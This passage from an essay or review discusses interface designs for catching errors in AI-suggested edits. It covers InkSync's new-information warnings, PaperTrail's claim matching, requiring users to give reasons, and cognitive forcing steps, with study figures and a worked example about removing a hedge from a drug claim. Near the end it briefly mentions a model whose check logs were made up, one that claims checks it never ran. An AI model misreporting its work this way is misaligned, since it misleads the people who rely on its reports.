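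Researchers do not yet know which kind of evidence helps most in ordinary code review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which surveyed people who review AI-written pull requests, lists the question as future work. Its candidates include records of the rationale, logs of checks run on the code, and traces of where the code came from.

### Warnings about new information

Software can point out which edits need checking. In *Beyond the Chat* (2023), Laban, Vig and colleagues built InkSync, a text editor in which GPT-4 suggests edits and labels each one according to whether it adds new information to the document. The idea is that a model may be unable to judge whether a fact is true but can usually detect whether it was already in the draft. When the researchers labelled 200 edits themselves, they agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5%.

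InkSync uses the label in three stages. First, if an edit adds information, the menu with the Accept and Dismiss buttons warns the writer that the information is unverified. Next, the writer can click Verify to get a list of suggested web searches, and then mark the edit as verified, incorrect or not sure. Finally, an auditor, who may be someone other than the writer, reviews the finished document. The audit screen highlights all text from the model, in yellow if it added information and in grey if it did not.

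The researchers tested these stages by having 35 people adapt sales emails for a fictional travel agency. The destinations were Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia, which the researchers expected participants to know little about. They instructed GPT-4 to put subtle errors into about half of its suggestions. Participants edited one email without warnings and one with them, then audited an email that another participant had edited.

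People kept 23.4% of the inaccurate edits out of their emails without warnings, and 43.5% with warnings and suggested searches. A later audit raised the share stopped or detected to 73%, so the auditors caught about half of the errors that the writers had missed.

The 44% is the share of inaccurate edits that people kept out of the emails, although the paper's introduction presents it as a reduction in the number they accepted. That number fell by about a quarter, from 2.3 to 1.7 per email, which is still a useful improvement.

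It is less clear that people became better at telling good edits from bad ones. Laban and colleagues do not report how many accurate edits people accepted, and someone who rejected more edits of every kind would also have kept out more errors. The email with warnings also seems to have come second for everyone, after participants had worked with an assistant that was wrong half the time. That experience alone may have made them more careful.

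Each check took an average of 44 seconds, and people checked about two of the six edits suggested for each email. They rated the warnings' usefulness 4.0 out of 5. In ordinary use, most new information from a good model would be correct, so most warnings would lead to a search that confirmed the edit. People might well stop searching after a while, and a study with six-minute tasks could not detect that.

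A more recent experiment had a less promising result. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that splits a chatbot's answers about scientific papers into separate claims and matches each claim to evidence in the papers. It marks claims that have no support, as well as claims in the papers that the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers at NASA edited two model-written drafts about Mars exploration, and could question the chatbot as they worked. They used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary links to sources for the other.

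With PaperTrail, participants' trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they changed the drafts no more than they did with links. The average similarity between the draft and the final text was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with links, where 1 means the two are identical. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that doubt alone does not change what people do when they are short of time and the interface is demanding.

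That conclusion may be too pessimistic, because the study measured how many words people changed, not whether the changes fixed errors. Restoring "may" to the drug sentence would have corrected a serious overstatement but barely altered the score. PaperTrail also marked the chatbot's answers rather than the draft, so people had to apply what they learned from the answers to the draft. InkSync's warning may have had more effect partly because it appears next to the Accept button for the edit it concerns.

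### Asking readers for their own reasons

A tool can also prompt readers to explain why they accept or reject an edit. Tao and colleagues required about half of their 129 students to do this for each of the eight suggestions. Those students accepted far fewer flawed suggestions than the others and about as many sound ones.

For a writer, the important figure may be how much of what they accepted was flawed. If H and F are again the acceptance rates for sound and flawed suggestions, and b is the proportion of all suggestions that are flawed, then

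> flawed share of accepted edits = bF / [bF + (1 − b)H]

Half of the suggestions in the experiment were flawed, so b is 0.5. The flawed share of accepted edits was therefore 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.81), or about 45%, for students who only chose, and 0.41 / (0.41 + 0.86), or about 32%, for those who also gave reasons.

A real assistant should do better than that. If only one suggestion in ten were flawed and people accepted them at the same rates, the flawed share of accepted suggestions would fall from 8% to 5%. Tao and colleagues warn against using their acceptance rates to estimate ordinary use, so this is only a rough estimate of the benefit.

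It was not enough to make students decide on each suggestion separately. A third group, which could accept everything with one choice, did so 32% of the time. Among students who had to choose suggestion by suggestion but gave no reasons, 31% still accepted all eight, and half of those took less than a minute over it. Among students who had to give reasons, 16% accepted everything. (The drop from 31% to 16% is suggestive, with a p-value of 0.068, but the drop in acceptance of flawed suggestions is much better established.)

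When students accepted a flawed suggestion, the reason they wrote was most often vague, such as "worth adding". Others relied on a general rule. One student accepted an invented theory with the comment "extra evidence always nice".

Some students gave the benefits stated in a suggestion as their own reasons for accepting it. This was most noticeable with the advice to put the central hypothesis after a long background section. Students repeated the claim that this would improve flow and readability, without asking whether a research proposal should be organised that way. A model's rationale can therefore give readers a ready answer to a question meant to make them think. A tool that prompts users for reasons might work better if it did so before showing the rationale.

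Some students may also have made the correct decision for the wrong reason. Only 14 of the students who rejected the invented theory mentioned any doubt about whether it was true. Another 18 objected only that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. Those 18 might have accepted an invented theory that supported their argument.

The experiment varied whether students had to give reasons but did not vary the model's reasons, and it can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of taking longer. Excluding those who accepted everything, students spent a median of 37 seconds per suggestion when they had to give reasons and 15 seconds when they did not. Being asked for reasons may also have led students to suspect that some suggestions were bad, but general suspicion should have reduced acceptance of sound suggestions too, and acceptance of those did not fall. Tao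 and colleagues propose a comparison task in which students write something of similar length that involves no evaluation.

### Making readers think first

Requiring a reason is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might go through a checklist or take a "diagnostic time-out" before settling on a diagnosis.

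Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and explained its suggestions, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it.

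| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced overreliance by 16 points, but people's overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because they rejected a little more good advice as well as more bad advice. The published averages imply that, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% of the time with a forcing step. The gap between how often they accepted good advice and how often they accepted bad advice still widened, from about 8 points to 19, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. But they were still much worse at spotting the AI's errors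 than people who had no AI.

The students in Tao and colleagues' study, however, accepted as many sound suggestions as before. The difference may come from the task. A student could reread the draft and think about a suggestion, but someone who does not know a food's carbohydrate content may still not know it after thinking for 30 seconds.

Forcing steps also make users like a system less. Participants rated the systems with these steps as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose the design users preferred would therefore tend to choose the one that let more errors through.

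The benefits were also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by how much they enjoy demanding thought (their "need for cognition"). The forcing steps reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% among those who enjoy it more. Among the others, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance. Tao and colleagues similarly worry that if only students who already know the literature can spot a fake reference, a pause to think will mostly help those students, who need it least.

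Later experiments have had mixed results. According to the review of earlier work in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The steps worked particularly badly for people with a low need for cognition. The same review describes a gentler method that helped, in which an AI presented its assessment as a question. People judged better with this method than when the AI gave a causal explanation or no feedback.

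Companies quickly notice the time that checking takes. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports two randomised trials at Meta, where a model wrote patches in response to reviewers' comments. In the first trial, showing reviewers these patches made their reviews take longer, because they felt obliged to check the model's work as well as the author's. In the second, authors still saw the patches in full but reviewers had to click to expand them, and the slowdown disappeared.

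Meta counted the longer reviews as a problem, which is reasonable if the author will check the patch anyway. But we can't tell from review time alone whether the extra checking caught any bad patches. Meta hid suggestions behind a click so that reviewers could ignore them, whereas Buçinca and colleagues did so to make people think about them.

Researchers have begun to test forcing steps in writing assistants too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies them to an assistant's plans for a writing task. It describes the same trade-off between causing enough friction to make people think and causing so much that it can lower their performance or their trust in the tool.

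### The drug sentence in each design

None of these researchers tested an edit that removes a hedge. The table gives hypothetical examples of what a writer might see if each design were used to present the change from "may reduce" to "reduces" in a draft based on one small trial.

| Design | What the writer would see |
|---|---|
| Log of experiments, as in AutoSD | "Hypothesis: 'may' adds nothing. Check: the results section reports one trial with 80 patients. Conclusion: rejected." |
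| Warning about new information, as in InkSync | "may reduce" crossed out next to "reduces", probably with no warning |
| Claims matched to sources, as in PaperTrail | "The drug reduces deaths" marked as unsupported, or wrongly matched to a cautious sentence in the trial report |
| Required reason, as in Tao and colleagues' experiment | The edit and an empty box for the reason to accept or reject it |
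| Own decision first, as in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment | The original sentence and the question "Would you change this?", with the edit shown only after an answer |
| Assessment as a question | "Is your evidence strong enough to drop 'may'?" |

The log would be the most informative, but only if the software actually ran the check. If it quoted the line about the trial from the draft, the writer could confirm it in seconds. If the model only wrote that it had checked, the log would resemble the version of AutoSD whose results were made up.

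InkSync would probably miss the problem. It prompts GPT-4 to treat "a rephrasing of a fact already in the document" as adding nothing new, and the draft already mentions the drug, the deaths and the older patients. A writer could still see the crossed-out words. An auditor would have less information, because the audit screen shows the latest version of the text, without "may". The screen would highlight the model's wording in grey, as a low priority.

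A developer could add a second label that warns when an edit makes a claim more or less certain. This seems feasible, since Belem and colleagues already used a model to make such comparisons. But rewrites change certainty so often that users would soon tire of a warning on every such edit. A warning only when the new version is more certain would appear less often and still cover the drug sentence.

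An empty box might not help much, because a writer who had already read "More concise and direct" could type "shorter" and move on. Tao and colleagues recommend more specific prompts that name what to evaluate and what evidence to look for. For this edit, the prompt could be "What does the new sentence claim that the old one did not?", which is hard to answer without noticing that the edit removed "may".

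Asking writers to decide first might work well for a single sentence, because someone who has just considered the original is likely to remember the hedge, but it would be exhausting for a whole document. The students who gave reasons spent about 22 seconds longer on each suggestion, and at that rate forty edits would take about 15 extra minutes. Asking only about the ten edits that strengthened a claim would reduce this to less than four minutes. The writer would then depend on the software to pick the right ten, and might assume the other thirty were safe because the tool didn't ask about them.
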